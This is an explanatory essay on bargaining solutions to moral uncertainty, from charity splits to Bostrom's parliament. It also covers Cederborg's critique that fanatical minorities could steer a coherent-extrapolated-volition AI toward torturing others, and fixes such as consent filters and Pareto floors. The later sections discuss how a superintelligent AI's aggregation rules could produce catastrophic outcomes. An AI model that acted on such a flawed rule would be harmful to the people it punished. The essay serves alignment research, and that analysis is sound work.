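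One defence of the draw is that if many such donors drew lots separately, about 60 per cent of their combined money would go to A anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses an answer about moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that the two are better handled separately. Lloyd, in his 2022 working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, is not sure he finds the indifference implausible.

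The indifference arises because the Nash solution treats moral and factual uncertainty differently. Maximizing the weighted product is the same as maximizing 0.6 ln g₁ + 0.4 ln g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the theories' expected gains over the fallback. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so the rule favours agreements under which neither theory does very badly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this moral risk aversion. But the rule takes the logarithm only after averaging each theory's gain over the possible results of the draw, so a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 counts the same as a certain gain of 0.6.

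In one of their examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories chooses between two acts. The first act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in one state of the world, and the reverse in another, equally likely state. The second act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. If the theories' units are comparable, each act has an even chance of being worth 2 or 1, so MEC is indifferent. With (0, 0) as the fallback, the Nash solution selects the first act because the product of its expected values is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, compared with 2 × 1 = 2 for the second, even though choosing it doesn't lower the agent's risk of a bad result.

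The rule also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under that axiom, if an agent ranks two options equally, replacing one with the other as a lottery prize should make no difference to how the agent ranks the lottery. Measured from (0, 0), giving everything to A and giving everything to C both have a Nash product of zero, so they rank equally. A draw with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C should then rank equally with a certain win for A, but the first has a product of 0.51 and the second a product of zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from MEC must break one of the axioms of expected utility theory. The violation is still awkward for the draw, because the donor has a reason to draw again once it is over, as with meat and salad, whereas a donor who has split the money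 has nothing left to redraw.

Peitler's main objection to both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is that they can rank a lottery above all of its prizes. He calls a bargaining solution rational if it could express the preferences of someone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and such a ranking violates those axioms.

Peitler proposes the relative utilitarian solution instead, with weights if the parties are unequal. For the donor this means maximizing 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), which gives everything to A. With equal credences all divisions tie, including giving everything to one charity. Peitler accepts such results because he understands fairness as equal consideration, which does not require equal expected outcomes.

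His argument is about lotteries, so it is not a direct objection to dividing the money. It affects the split only because the Nash solution depends solely on expected utilities, which are the same for the split and the draw. A donor could prefer the split to both extremes and still reject the draw, but would need a rule that distinguishes the split from the draw.

### Giving each theory its own money

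Kaczmarek and colleagues, and also Lloyd, start from the split instead of deriving it. Their fallback gives the first theory 60 per cent of the budget to spend and the second 40 per cent. The split stands because the utilities always add up to 1, so no deal would suit both theories better. Random dictatorship uses a lottery instead of dividing the money, but it gives the same expected utilities, (0.6, 0.4), so neither theory has a reason to leave the split for it.

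The two fallbacks give different results if one theory is risk-averse. In Lloyd's example, the theory with 60 per cent credence assigns a utility of √a to the share a, so it values a certain 36 per cent of the budget as much as a 60 per cent chance of all of it. With random dictatorship as the fallback, the credence-weighted Nash solution gives this theory's charity only half the money. With (0, 0) as the fallback, it gives the charity about 43 per cent. With proportional shares as the fallback, the charity keeps its 60 per cent. Lloyd sees no reason why the right gift should depend on each theory's attitude to risk. This is a good point, because the donor knows exactly what each gift will do, and the charity gets less only because of how the theory would rank gambles that nobody needs to take.

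Proportional shares also limit what an improbable theory can require. On Plant's account, someone with 10 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that the rich should give away most of their wealth would give roughly 10 per cent, perhaps a little more. Under MEC, the same credence might require giving nearly everything, since common-sense morality permits such generosity. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more permissive than Plant, allowing the agent either to keep the common-sense theory's share or to give it away as well if that theory is indifferent between the two.

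One objection is that the urge to diversify may just be a bad habit. Lloyd reports that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund put only one fifth into bonds. He replies that his intuition about moral theories survives reflection better than any intuition in favour of dividing money this way under factual uncertainty. He also thinks moral errors do not average out, because a theory that is wrong about one donation is wrong about every other donation of the same kind. Someone who bets on a long series of dice rolls, by contrast, can expect good and bad luck to average out, which is a reason to maximize expected value each time. This difference weakens the case for MEC, but it does not show that shares should match credences, since it would equally support giving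 each theory half.

Another objection is that proportional shares ignore stakes. Suppose the donor's credence moves from the second theory to a version with the same rankings, but on which every difference matters a hundred times more. The shares do not change, although MEC would give that version far more influence. Lloyd replies that such comparisons between theories have no meaning. If a unit of average happiness counted as much on one utilitarian theory as a unit of total happiness does on another, then raising the population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness would matter 12 billion times more on the second theory. He argues that no other exchange rate gives sensible results in every case. But one badly matched pair does not show that comparison fails for all pairs. If it sometimes succeeds, proportional shares ignore relevant information.

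Giving theories property also lets them trade across decisions. In Lloyd's example, a donor with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend in each of two years. The first theory mostly values something that money can buy only in the first year, and the second theory mostly values something that money can buy only in the second. If each theory directs half the spending every year, each gets a utility of 750. If the first theory directs all the spending in the first year and the second theory directs all of it in the second, each gets 1,100.

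If the donor's credences change between the years, Lloyd would recalculate the deal as though the donor had always held the new ones, so that nobody is bound by a theory they have since rejected. In reply to the small-worlds problem, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose limiting the options in such a deal to all the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can settle the killing and the donation together, so she should let two die and give to reduce extinction risk. This makes the size of the bargain less arbitrary, but an agent who can plan further ahead may reach a different verdict on the same killing, as happened when Jenny included the massacre.

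### A third charity

Now add charity B, which is worth 0.7 per unit on both theories. If the donor is funding both A and C and moves a small amount e from each to B, the move loses e and gains 0.7 × 2e on each theory, a net gain of 0.4e. An efficient agreement therefore never funds both A and C. If B were worth 0.5 or less per unit, the move would not be an improvement on either theory, and the donor would keep the 60/40 split.

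If B gets everything, the utilities are (0.7, 0.7), so the first theory gains 0.1 over the fallback of (0.6, 0.4) and the second gains 0.3. The first theory has less to gain because it already controls more of the money, which gives it leverage to bargain for some funding for A. Let b be B's share, with the rest going to A. The first theory's gain is (1 − b) + 0.7b − 0.6 = 0.4 − 0.3b, and the second's is 0.7b − 0.4.

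With equal weights, the Nash solution maximizes (0.4 − 0.3b)(0.7b − 0.4). This quadratic equals zero at b = 4/3 and b = 4/7, so it peaks halfway between them, at b = 20/21. The donor puts about 95 per cent into B and 5 per cent into A.

With credences as weights, the solution maximizes 0.6 ln(0.4 − 0.3b) + 0.4 ln(0.7b − 0.4). The slope is zero where 0.18/(0.4 − 0.3b) = 0.28/(0.7b − 0.4), which simplifies to 0.21b = 0.184, so B now gets about 88 per cent. A gets more than before because credence now affects both the fallback and the division of the gains.

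Lloyd does not use the Nash solution for these deals, because it cannot handle theories that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. His rule considers all the efficient agreements that both theories rank at least as high as the fallback. An agreement's score under each theory is the fraction of these agreements that the theory ranks no higher, and the rule selects the agreement whose lower score is highest. Here the agreements range from 3/7 of the budget for A and 4/7 for B to 6/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The rule selects the midpoint of this range, which gives 1/7 to A and 6/7 to B.

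| Rule and fallback | Share for A | Share for B | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight Nash, proportional shares | 5% | 95% | (0.714, 0.667) |
| Credence-weighted Nash, proportional shares | 12% | 88% | (0.737, 0.613) |
| Lloyd's rule, proportional shares | 14% | 86% | (0.743, 0.600) |
| Credence-weighted Nash, (0, 0) | 0% | 100% | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Relative utilitarian, weighted by credence | 0% | 100% | (0.7, 0.7) |

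All five results leave both theories better off than the 60/40 split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, with a fallback of (0, 0), the Nash solution gives B everything for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. The disagreement over whether to split the money between A and C therefore matters much less when both theories like another option.

### Splits that suit nobody

Dividing a budget works well when a small share of the money is useful by each theory's standards and the projects do not interfere with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor whose projects do interfere. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and in anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours contraception. If she gives half her money to each project, the extra births and the prevented births cancel out, and the result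 is no better than wasting the money on either theory. Providing bed nets against malaria has some value on both theories.

If f, c and m are the shares for fertility, contraception and malaria, the utilities are 10f − 10c + 3m for total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m for anti-natalism. Splitting the budget evenly between fertility and contraception gives both theories 0, while spending it all on malaria bed nets gives both 3. The Nash solution selects bed nets, even though each theory assigns more than three times as much value to another programme.

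Plant suggests that such a deal may fail when the shares are very unequal. If one theory has £1,000 and the other £1, the first may prefer to fund its own programme and let the other cancel out a tiny part of it. This is true if the only alternative is to give all the money to the compromise. But each theory could move £1 to bed nets and leave the remaining £999 in the first theory's programme, which makes both better off.

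The first condition fails when a project needs a minimum amount of money. In the earlier case with only A and C, a gift below the minimum would then achieve nothing, while a larger gift would still be worth its share of the budget. If proportional shares are the fallback, the result depends on how large the minimum is.

| Minimum gift, as a share of the budget | Fallback utilities | Equal-weight Nash | Credence-weighted Nash |
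|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | (0.6, 0.4) | 60/40 split | 60/40 split |
| Above 40%, up to 60% | (0.6, 0) | A gets everything with an 80% chance, otherwise C does | The same, with an 84% chance |
| Above 60% | (0, 0) | The same, with a 50% chance | The same, with a 60% chance |

In the last row, a lottery is the only real compromise, because any split meant to satisfy both theories achieves nothing for either. This reverses the usual preference for splitting. The table also shows a weakness in using credence only to set the shares, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do. As the minimum rises, A's chance falls from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, although the donor's credences stay the same. Once both shares are useless, the fallback no longer reflects the credences at all.

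Kaczmarek and colleagues could reply that the resources here are not really divisible. In their flooded mine example, the agent can divide the bricks between two shafts, but they treat the decision as a choice between separate options because a partial block kills all the animals. For such choices, they give each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in that theory. With tickets, A would get 60 per cent in expectation in every row. But the fallback would then be random dictatorship again, and someone would have to specify how high the minimum must be before tickets replace shares.

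Sometimes the theories can divide a different resource. Lloyd considers a woman torn between a theory that favours global health and one that favours work on climate change. If climate research is impossible part-time, the climate theory would have to trade for the other theory's share of her working hours, and may not have enough to offer in exchange. She might then work full-time as a software developer and divide her income between the two causes according to her credences.

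A project may also need several goods together. Suppose a donor has nurses and medicines, and two theories each recommend running a clinic, but in different places. Both clinics can run if each theory gets a share of both goods, but neither can if one theory gets all the nurses and the other all the medicines. A bargaining rule will avoid the second division as long as the utilities reflect that a clinic needs both goods.

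A lottery cannot help if the value systems leave something out. Suppose a person would find a future worthless unless it were both happy and varied, but a faulty extrapolation produces one value system in which only happiness matters and another in which only variety matters. If the choice is between a happy, monotonous future and a miserable, varied one, a coin toss gives each value system an expected utility of one half, but the person gets a worthless future either way.

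### What cannot be divided

Some choices cannot be divided into shares. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, an agent can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man named George into its path. The agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that recommends this and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a compromise in which the agent dangles George's legs over the track, so that he survives and one of the strangers is saved. This violates George's rights rather than respecting nine tenths of them. Plant makes a similar point about a meal that is part meat and part salad, which is still seriously wrong according to the stricter theory and barely better than salad according to the other.

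Lloyd also uses lottery tickets for such choices. When there are several indivisible items, he holds a separate draw for each, so with many items the result comes close to proportional shares. This is usually less risky than one draw for everything, but it can be worse when projects need a minimum amount of funding. If a budget consists of ten equal grants and each charity needs at least seven, ten separate draws at 60/40 leave both charities short about 56 per cent of the time, while a single draw for the whole budget always gives one of them enough.

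If each theory has a ticket in the lottery, there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent pushes George. One of Kaczmarek and colleagues finds this plausible, but another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which the theories bargain as if the draw would take place, but the agent then does whatever was most likely to win, which is to leave George alone. They argue that this addition is not arbitrary, because such a theory is meant to recommend a definite course of action.

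The second version has many of the problems they wanted to avoid in other rules. Suppose the donor with 60 per cent credence in the first theory inherits ten paintings of equal value and decides where to give each one as it arrives, without planning the series. A is the more likely winner every time, so it gets all ten. If the donor sold the paintings and divided the money, C would get 40 per cent.

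## Humanity's extrapolated wishes with random dictatorship as the fallback

Members of Bostrom's imaginary parliament also bargain as if a random draw would decide the outcome, but the parliament then acts on the option that was most likely to win. He described it briefly in 2009 as a way for one person to deal with moral uncertainty. Yudkowsky later suggested using it to combine the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive. But when the parties are people, a small group that wants everyone else to suffer can gain a lot of control over the result.

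### From theories to people

Bostrom wanted the delegates to believe in a random draw so that a bare majority would not have absolute power. In his example, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces, someone has 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates make concessions on the issues that matter most to the utilitarians, so the person might give some income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

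*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this kind of draw proportional chances voting. Like Bostrom, Newberry and Ord would have the delegates believe that the draw will decide the outcome without actually holding it, so that an option that hardly anyone supports cannot win by luck. Because the parliament is imaginary, its designer can stipulate that the delegates don't notice the deception, as real politicians eventually would.

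This belief makes random dictatorship the fallback, because delegates who make no deals vote for their own side's favourite. Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" because delegates may vote for a compromise after negotiating. But the negotiation still starts from the lottery over favourites, and no delegate has a reason to accept a deal they consider worse than that lottery.

In Newberry and Ord's own example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a view that counts only human welfare and ranks the pie first and the curry last. The rest of her credence is divided among three views that object to the pie, one of which also objects to the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because none of the views objects to it strongly. But the human-welfare delegates think the pie has a 40 per cent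 chance if they refuse every deal. Since they rank the curry last, they would vote for it only in return for something on another issue.

The Arbital entry on coherent extrapolated volition applies the parliament model to people to explain why a few with strong wishes could prevail over many with weak ones. For example, a minority who care about animals could use some of their influence to protect them. Most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so the minority should get their way. The entry describes it as reasonable that this would use up some of their bargaining strength.

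This arrangement is much harder to defend when the people who need protection must make concessions to get it. If somebody wants to hurt Alice, her delegate must give something up to prevent it, and it is worth giving up more to prevent a worse harm.

### A few people who want everyone else punished

Cederborg describes the resulting problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), where CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition. He assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, so the extrapolation causes no trouble. He has the delegates take a single vote on which successor AI to build, because separate votes can produce a cycle. As Newberry and Ord show, if three theories each have a third of the seats, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

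A tiny number of people in this parliament are fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. They are spoilers, since they would want this punishment even if it gave them no bargaining advantage. If there is no deal, their delegates vote for the worst punishment, and all the delegates believe this gives it a small chance of happening. The fanatics would gladly trade that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics would also prefer the lesser punishment to even a small risk of the worst one. Most delegates on both sides therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

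The lesser punishment could still be horrific, since it only has to be far better than the worst thing the AI could do. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments each mind for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates will accept even this if the AI can think of something far worse.

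A later commenter on the post asked for a smaller example, perhaps with five people, cake and spanking. Suppose four of the five value cake at 1, nothing at 0 and a spanking at −10, while the fifth wants to spank the others. Random dictatorship is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 to each of the four. They would give up the cake, and even accept a light smack worth −1, to avoid random dictatorship.

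The fanatics have leverage only because the delegates wrongly believe that a lottery would decide the vote. If negotiations failed, the maximum punishment would get only the fanatics' few votes, and it would lose unless the heretics' votes were so scattered among different favourites that the fanatics formed the largest bloc. The heretics could usually refuse to deal and be safe, but the designer has made sure that their delegates do not know this. Chance voting was supposed to spare the agent a real lottery, but with spoilers in the parliament, the delegates make large concessions to avoid a lottery that will never take place.

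### Yudkowsky's numbers and the general threshold

In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky supposes that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. An empty future is worth 0, a good one is worth 1 and hell is worth −100. If the other 99 per cent agree on what a good future is, random dictatorship is worth this much to each of them:

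0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

Everyone except the spoilers therefore prefers an empty future to the lottery, so the spoilers can demand that all the future's resources be used their way in exchange for doing no harm, and the others are better off agreeing.

More generally, let s be the spoilers' share of the population and h the number of times worse their favourite outcome is than the good future is good. The lottery is then worth

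(1 − s) − sh = 1 − s(1 + h)

to everyone else. This is below 0 if h is greater than (1 − s)/s. For spoilers who make up 1 per cent of the population, the threshold is 99, so Yudkowsky's figure of 100 is just above it. For one person in a thousand it is 999, and for a single spoiler among eight billion people it is about eight billion. There is no reason for the concessions to stop at an empty future. If h is 10,000 and the spoilers are still 1 per cent, the lottery is worth −99.01, and the others would accept something almost as bad as the hell in Yudkowsky's example.

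The formula also shows what each of the two conditions contributes. If a spoiler who won the draw could waste the future but not hurt anybody, h would be 0 and the lottery would be worth 0.99. The others would then give up at most 0.01, which matches the spoilers' share of the population. Yudkowsky calls one of the conditions "negative skew", meaning that the same resources can do far more harm than good. It gives the spoilers no leverage if the fallback offers them no chance of doing the harm. Under random dictatorship, every party has some chance of unlimited control, so spoilers who want to do more harm can obtain more. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* illustrates this with Bill, who thinks that all other people deserve to suffer. The more he wants them to suffer, the more his delegate can ask for.

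How large h could be depends on people's preferences and on what an AI can do. If h is 99, a person is indifferent between an empty future and a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of a good future and a 1 per cent chance of the worst one. For one spoiler among eight billion to have the same leverage, everybody else would have to prefer an empty future to a good one that carried a one in eight billion chance of the worst outcome. Some people might, especially if an AI could create enormous numbers of suffering minds. Others might accept so small a risk for a good future, however bad the worst outcome was, and very small groups of spoilers could then not obtain much from them.

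### Which deal a solution rule would pick

The empty future is nearly the worst deal the others would accept, but a solution rule may select a better one. Suppose the spoilers value the good future at 0, an empty future at 0.5, some lesser punishment of the others at 0.9 and the worst outcome at 1. For the others, the first three outcomes are worth 1, 0 and −50. The others have a weight of 0.99, so each person counts equally, and the parties can agree on lotteries. The table gives the others' utility under each rule. The relative utilitarian scales run from each party's worst option to its best.

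| Worst outcome for the others | Random dictatorship itself | Nash, from random dictatorship | Nash, from the anti-utopia point | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 0 | −38 | 0 |
| −10,000,000 | −99,999.01 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

With Yudkowsky's figure of 100 and random dictatorship as the fallback, the Nash solution gives the good future a 97 per cent chance and the empty one 3 per cent. At that figure, the spoilers can make the empty future certain only if they can push the others close to the least they would accept, for example with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Under the Nash solution and these utilities, the agreement is a certain empty future only once the worst outcome is at least 9,801 times as bad as the good future is good. Nobody has fully specified how the delegates negotiate, so it is unclear which threshold applies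 to the parliament.

But if the possible harm is large enough, this makes little difference. All three calculations in the bottom row select the lesser punishment. On a scale that extends to −10,000,000, the others' values for the good future, the empty future and the lesser punishment are all within a hundred-thousandth of the top. The others therefore seem almost indifferent among the three, so the spoilers' preference decides the result. Cederborg makes a similar point about the parliament, whose rules treat the heretics as nearly indifferent between the lesser punishment and what they really want.

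The relative utilitarian solution gives this result without using a fallback, so replacing random dictatorship doesn't solve the whole problem if the worst outcomes still set the parties' scales. Using the anti-utopia point as the fallback makes matters worse in the first two rows, because the others then bargain from the spoilers' favourite outcome rather than from a small chance of it.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline" in the Arbital note. He adds that anyone who cannot reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. He thinks implementing it was probably never a good project for people of ordinary intelligence, even with a long time to deliberate. The entry had included the parliament since 2016, so the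 flaw had gone uncorrected for about seven years.

### Why moral theories rarely cause this problem

A moral theory could hold that followers of rival theories deserve to suffer. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* grants that such a theory would dominate Bostrom's original parliament. But any one person is unlikely to give credence to such a theory, whereas among billions of people, some certainly want others to be hurt. The belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, for example, is not especially unusual.

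One theory's favourite option can be terrible by another's standards even without hostility. A total utilitarian could favour a fertility programme, which is terrible according to anti-natalism, without being hostile to anti-natalists. The harm in these cases is limited because one donor or planner has only a few options, and most of them are not catastrophic under any theory. Someone with the power to shape the whole future would have less reason to expect such a limit.

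The agent can also respond more easily than the designer of an AI for humanity. If the agent finds that a cruel theory with 1 per cent credence is determining their decisions, they may reconsider that credence or leave the theory out without wronging anybody. The designer would need to justify leaving a person out of humanity's parliament, since that person has wishes and interests besides the cruel one.

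### Whether extrapolation would remove the wish

One reply is that cruel wishes would not survive extrapolation. People may want heretics punished because of factual mistakes, or because they have never thought seriously about what the punishment would be like. In the discussion under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, one commenter suggests that heresy may mean nothing to people who know what the universe is really like. The commenter also points out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, so at least some fanatics tolerate benefits to heretics. But the commenter later gave only a 20 per cent chance that the beliefs behind such a fanatic's demands would fail to survive extrapolation, and called the figure not very stable.

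Cederborg replies that some people's hostility isn't based on facts or arguments. His example is Bob, who thinks that an AI powerful enough to punish heretics is unethical if it fails to do so. Bob doesn't weigh this failure against the AI's good deeds, much as a murderer remains a murderer whatever he does afterwards. His hostility has no premise for new information to disprove, and even if his view were wrong under an objectively correct morality, learning this need not change what he wants.

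If extrapolation changed 99 of every 100 spoilers, their share would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and the threshold for h would rise from 99 to 9,999. This would be a real improvement, but it would not be enough if an AI can do almost unlimited harm and people fear it accordingly.

Designers could also adjust the extrapolation until the extrapolated versions of people like Bob were harmless. Cederborg thinks this would be a very bad idea, because it would mean rewriting Bob's whole moral outlook in ways Bob would find horrific. The same procedure would also apply to everybody else, with effects that are hard to foresee. It would then be unclear whether the AI was finding out what people would want or giving them wishes the designers preferred.

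The Arbital entry contains a different safeguard, in case 90 per cent of people would happily live in a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. Before acting, the AI extrapolates whether those who contributed to the project would approve or reject its plan. If they would reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards the parts that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes or welfare. If the contributors would reject the second plan too, the AI shuts down safely.

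This could remove Cederborg's fanatics, and the first verdict might stop a plan that gave in to them. But someone must still choose a rule for combining the contributors' wishes when they disagree, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Cederborg argues that a related safeguard, a "last judge" whose extrapolated self can veto the result, might prevent a disaster but could itself fail, so it does not make a dangerous plan safe to attempt.

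### Removing the draw

If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, a tiny group of spoilers would have no leverage, but any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a case in which 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Any voting rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, meaning that it always adopts an option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote, gives this majority what it wants.

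The condition seems harmless in ordinary elections because a majority that barely cares about persecution will not start a civil war over it, and constitutions limit what the winners can do. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without burdening or endangering the majority, so even a very weak preference would decide the outcome.

Belief in a draw protects the minority in this case. Suppose the majority values a good future for everyone at 1 and the same future with persecution at 1.01. If the majority ignores the minority's wishes, the minority will vote for a future that is worth nothing to the majority. Insisting on persecution is then worth 0.51 × 1.01, or about 0.52, to the majority, while a deal in which everyone lives well is worth 1, so the majority gives up the persecution.

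Newberry and Ord count this as an advantage of proportional chances voting. Everyone has to bargain even with small minorities to keep results they strongly want to avoid out of the final draw. But the rule protects minorities by making it risky to ignore them, whether they want to be left alone or to hurt others. Making the draw less likely would reduce the leverage of minorities that want to hurt others, but it would also weaken the protection for those that want to be left alone. One could also keep the draw and permit votes only for Pareto improvements, although Cederborg argues that no action by a powerful AI would be a Pareto improvement for billions of people.

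### Giving people a say over wishes about themselves

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests changing which wishes the AI considers. The AI would ignore any preference about an ordinary person, whom he calls Steve, unless that preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule would apply to preferences about everyone else. A fanatic's wish to punish Steve fails both tests, so the fanatic's delegate couldn't vote for it.

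This consent filter removes the threat that gave the spoilers their leverage. Even if their next choice were an empty future, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to everybody else in Yudkowsky's example, instead of −0.01. The filter also treats everyone alike and lets the spoilers keep their influence over other matters. Cederborg presents it as a large family of possible designs rather than a finished one. He mainly wants to show that the parliament's rules cause the problem and that it is avoidable even in a population that includes fanatics.

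It is hard to say which preferences are about Steve. Bob's demand is formally about the AI, since he doesn't want an AI he considers unethical to control the future. In practice, only an AI that punished Steve would satisfy him. A sensible reading of the filter would exclude this demand, but the filter must then consider what a preference would require as well as what it mentions. Many ordinary wishes also require something of other people. For example, my wish for a quiet street requires my neighbour to turn his music down, which he may not approve of.

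The test of concern for well-being raises a similar question, because some persecutors have sincerely believed that suffering would save their victims' souls. Cederborg relies on common-sense readings of the filter's terms, which would presumably rule out such punishment. But someone would have to put those readings into a form that a very capable AI could apply to unforeseen cases.

The filter also protects only the people it covers. Someone may want to create new minds and mistreat them, and minds that do not yet exist cannot withhold their approval. In Arbital's example of the selfish 90 per cent, the victims are artificial people, so a filter covering only existing humans would not protect them. Extending the filter to every mind the AI might create would solve this, but would require deciding which possible minds count.

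In 2025, a commenter on the later post proposed removing only wishes that other people suffer or have their preferences frustrated. People could still want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but not want him to be miserable. Anyone who just enjoyed the sight of burning heretics could watch a simulation. Cederborg objects that many dangerous preferences would pass this test. For example, George might think it would be rather nice if heretics received a certain treatment, and describe the treatment without mentioning suffering. He need not hate anybody or feel strongly about it. If the treatment is terrible for the heretics, his delegate gains the same advantage as a fanatic's. Cederborg concludes that no list of forbidden types of preference will be complete, and that each person needs influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts.

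### Cederborg's case against any AI that serves a group

In the 2025 post, Cederborg extends the objection to every AI that does what a group wants, however the designers define the group's will. He includes the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition, majority voting, and the sum of variance-scaled utilities, which a single-option voter can dominate. In each case, billions of other people decide which preferences about Steve the AI adopts, and Steve has negligible influence. Cederborg concludes that Steve has no reason to expect the AI to want to help him rather than hurt him, and should oppose it.

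He argues that giving Steve this influence is incompatible with serving the group. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, and they all feel equally strongly. Nobody has any view about personal autonomy, and changing him would have no side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave. If it instead leaves him alone because it gives people a say over preferences about themselves, then by definition it does not serve the group.

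The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but it assumes away the wishes that would usually protect Dave. Most people have views about autonomy, so an AI that served a real group might leave him alone. Cederborg could reply that Dave would then be safe only because other people happened to want him to be.

He also compares a group with a person's body. Suppose Gregg wants to move his mind to a computer and let his cells die. An AI that understood Gregg and did what he wanted would kill the cells. Similarly, what is good for a group need not be good for its members. But working out what Gregg wants does not involve any wishes of his cells, whereas a group's will is built from its members' wishes, which normally include a strong wish not to be tortured. The comparison therefore makes harm to individuals look more natural than it is. Still, in Yudkowsky's example 99 per cent of people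 want a good future, and the procedure can leave them with nothing even though it takes account of that wish.

Lack of control does not by itself show that an AI is as likely to hurt Steve as to help him. People have little control over what most strangers want for them, yet most strangers wish them no harm. Whether the few who do get their way depends on the fallback, the solution rule and the options that set the parties' scales. In the table's top row, the relative utilitarian solution gives the spoilers nothing. Cederborg's argument is stronger as a warning about risk. The possible harm is enormous, and the parliament was fairly popular for years before anyone noticed its flaw, so a new rule that seems fair may have a similar undiscovered flaw.

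Much of the later discussion concerns whether anyone would build such an AI. The commenter Seth Herd thinks developers will first aim for AI that follows instructions, and would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. He considers those designs more urgent to analyze. Cederborg replies that an instruction-following AI could be a step towards one that acts for all of humanity, and that its owners might have little time to examine the second design before they lost power to people with other values. He also does not think they could leave the choice of rule to the first AI, because people disagree about how to settle their disagreements. Somebody would have to tell the AI how to combine people's answers before it could work out what humanity wants.

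## Agreements that must leave everyone better off than inaction or the status quo

Spoilers have leverage in humanity's parliament because they could win the draw and gain unlimited control. One fix is to keep the draw but let the winner choose only among Pareto improvements on some baseline, such as a world without a very powerful AI. Nobody can then end up worse off than the baseline, so everyone has a reason to take part, and spoilers can't win concessions by giving up a chance to torture people.

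In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argues that people planning to use powerful AI must propose plans that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". One practical reason he gives is that engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. He would look for the Nash solution with random dictatorship as the fallback. Cederborg objected that a few fanatics would dominate the result. Davidad answered that the random dictator would only pick which Pareto improvement to carry out, measured against "no superintelligence". His proposal therefore has both a floor, the world without superintelligence, and a fallback, a random dictator's choice among the options above that floor.

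The floor makes a large difference in Yudkowsky's example, where 1 per cent of people want a hell worth −100 to everyone else and a good future is worth 1. Suppose a world without superintelligence is worth 0.1 to the other 99 per cent. If one of the 1 per cent wins the draw, the floor prevents them from imposing anything worse than that. The draw is then worth at least 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991 to the 99 per cent, instead of −0.01.

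But this assumes that the spoilers prefer the good future to the floor. If they would rather have no superintelligence than one that makes heretics happy, the rule excludes the good future too. The floor gives everyone a veto, including the spoilers, even though it takes away their lottery ticket.

### One objector is enough

Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that anything a powerful AI could do, including doing nothing, makes things worse for somebody in a large group. The delegates would then have no options to vote on.

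Two of his characters, Bob and Dave, illustrate this. Bob thinks an AI is unethical if it could punish heretics but doesn't, and he would rather have no powerful AI than let an unethical one decide the world's future. Dave is a heretic who does not want to be punished. The utilities below are invented, with the baseline at 0 for both.

| Outcome | Bob | Dave |
|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
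| The AI helps people and leaves Dave alone | −1 | 1 |
| The AI helps people and punishes Dave | 1 | −100 |
| The AI exists but never acts | −1 | 0 |

Every outcome that includes the AI is below 0 for one of them, and the baseline is no longer available once the AI exists. Adding options doesn't help, because under each one the AI either punishes Dave or doesn't.

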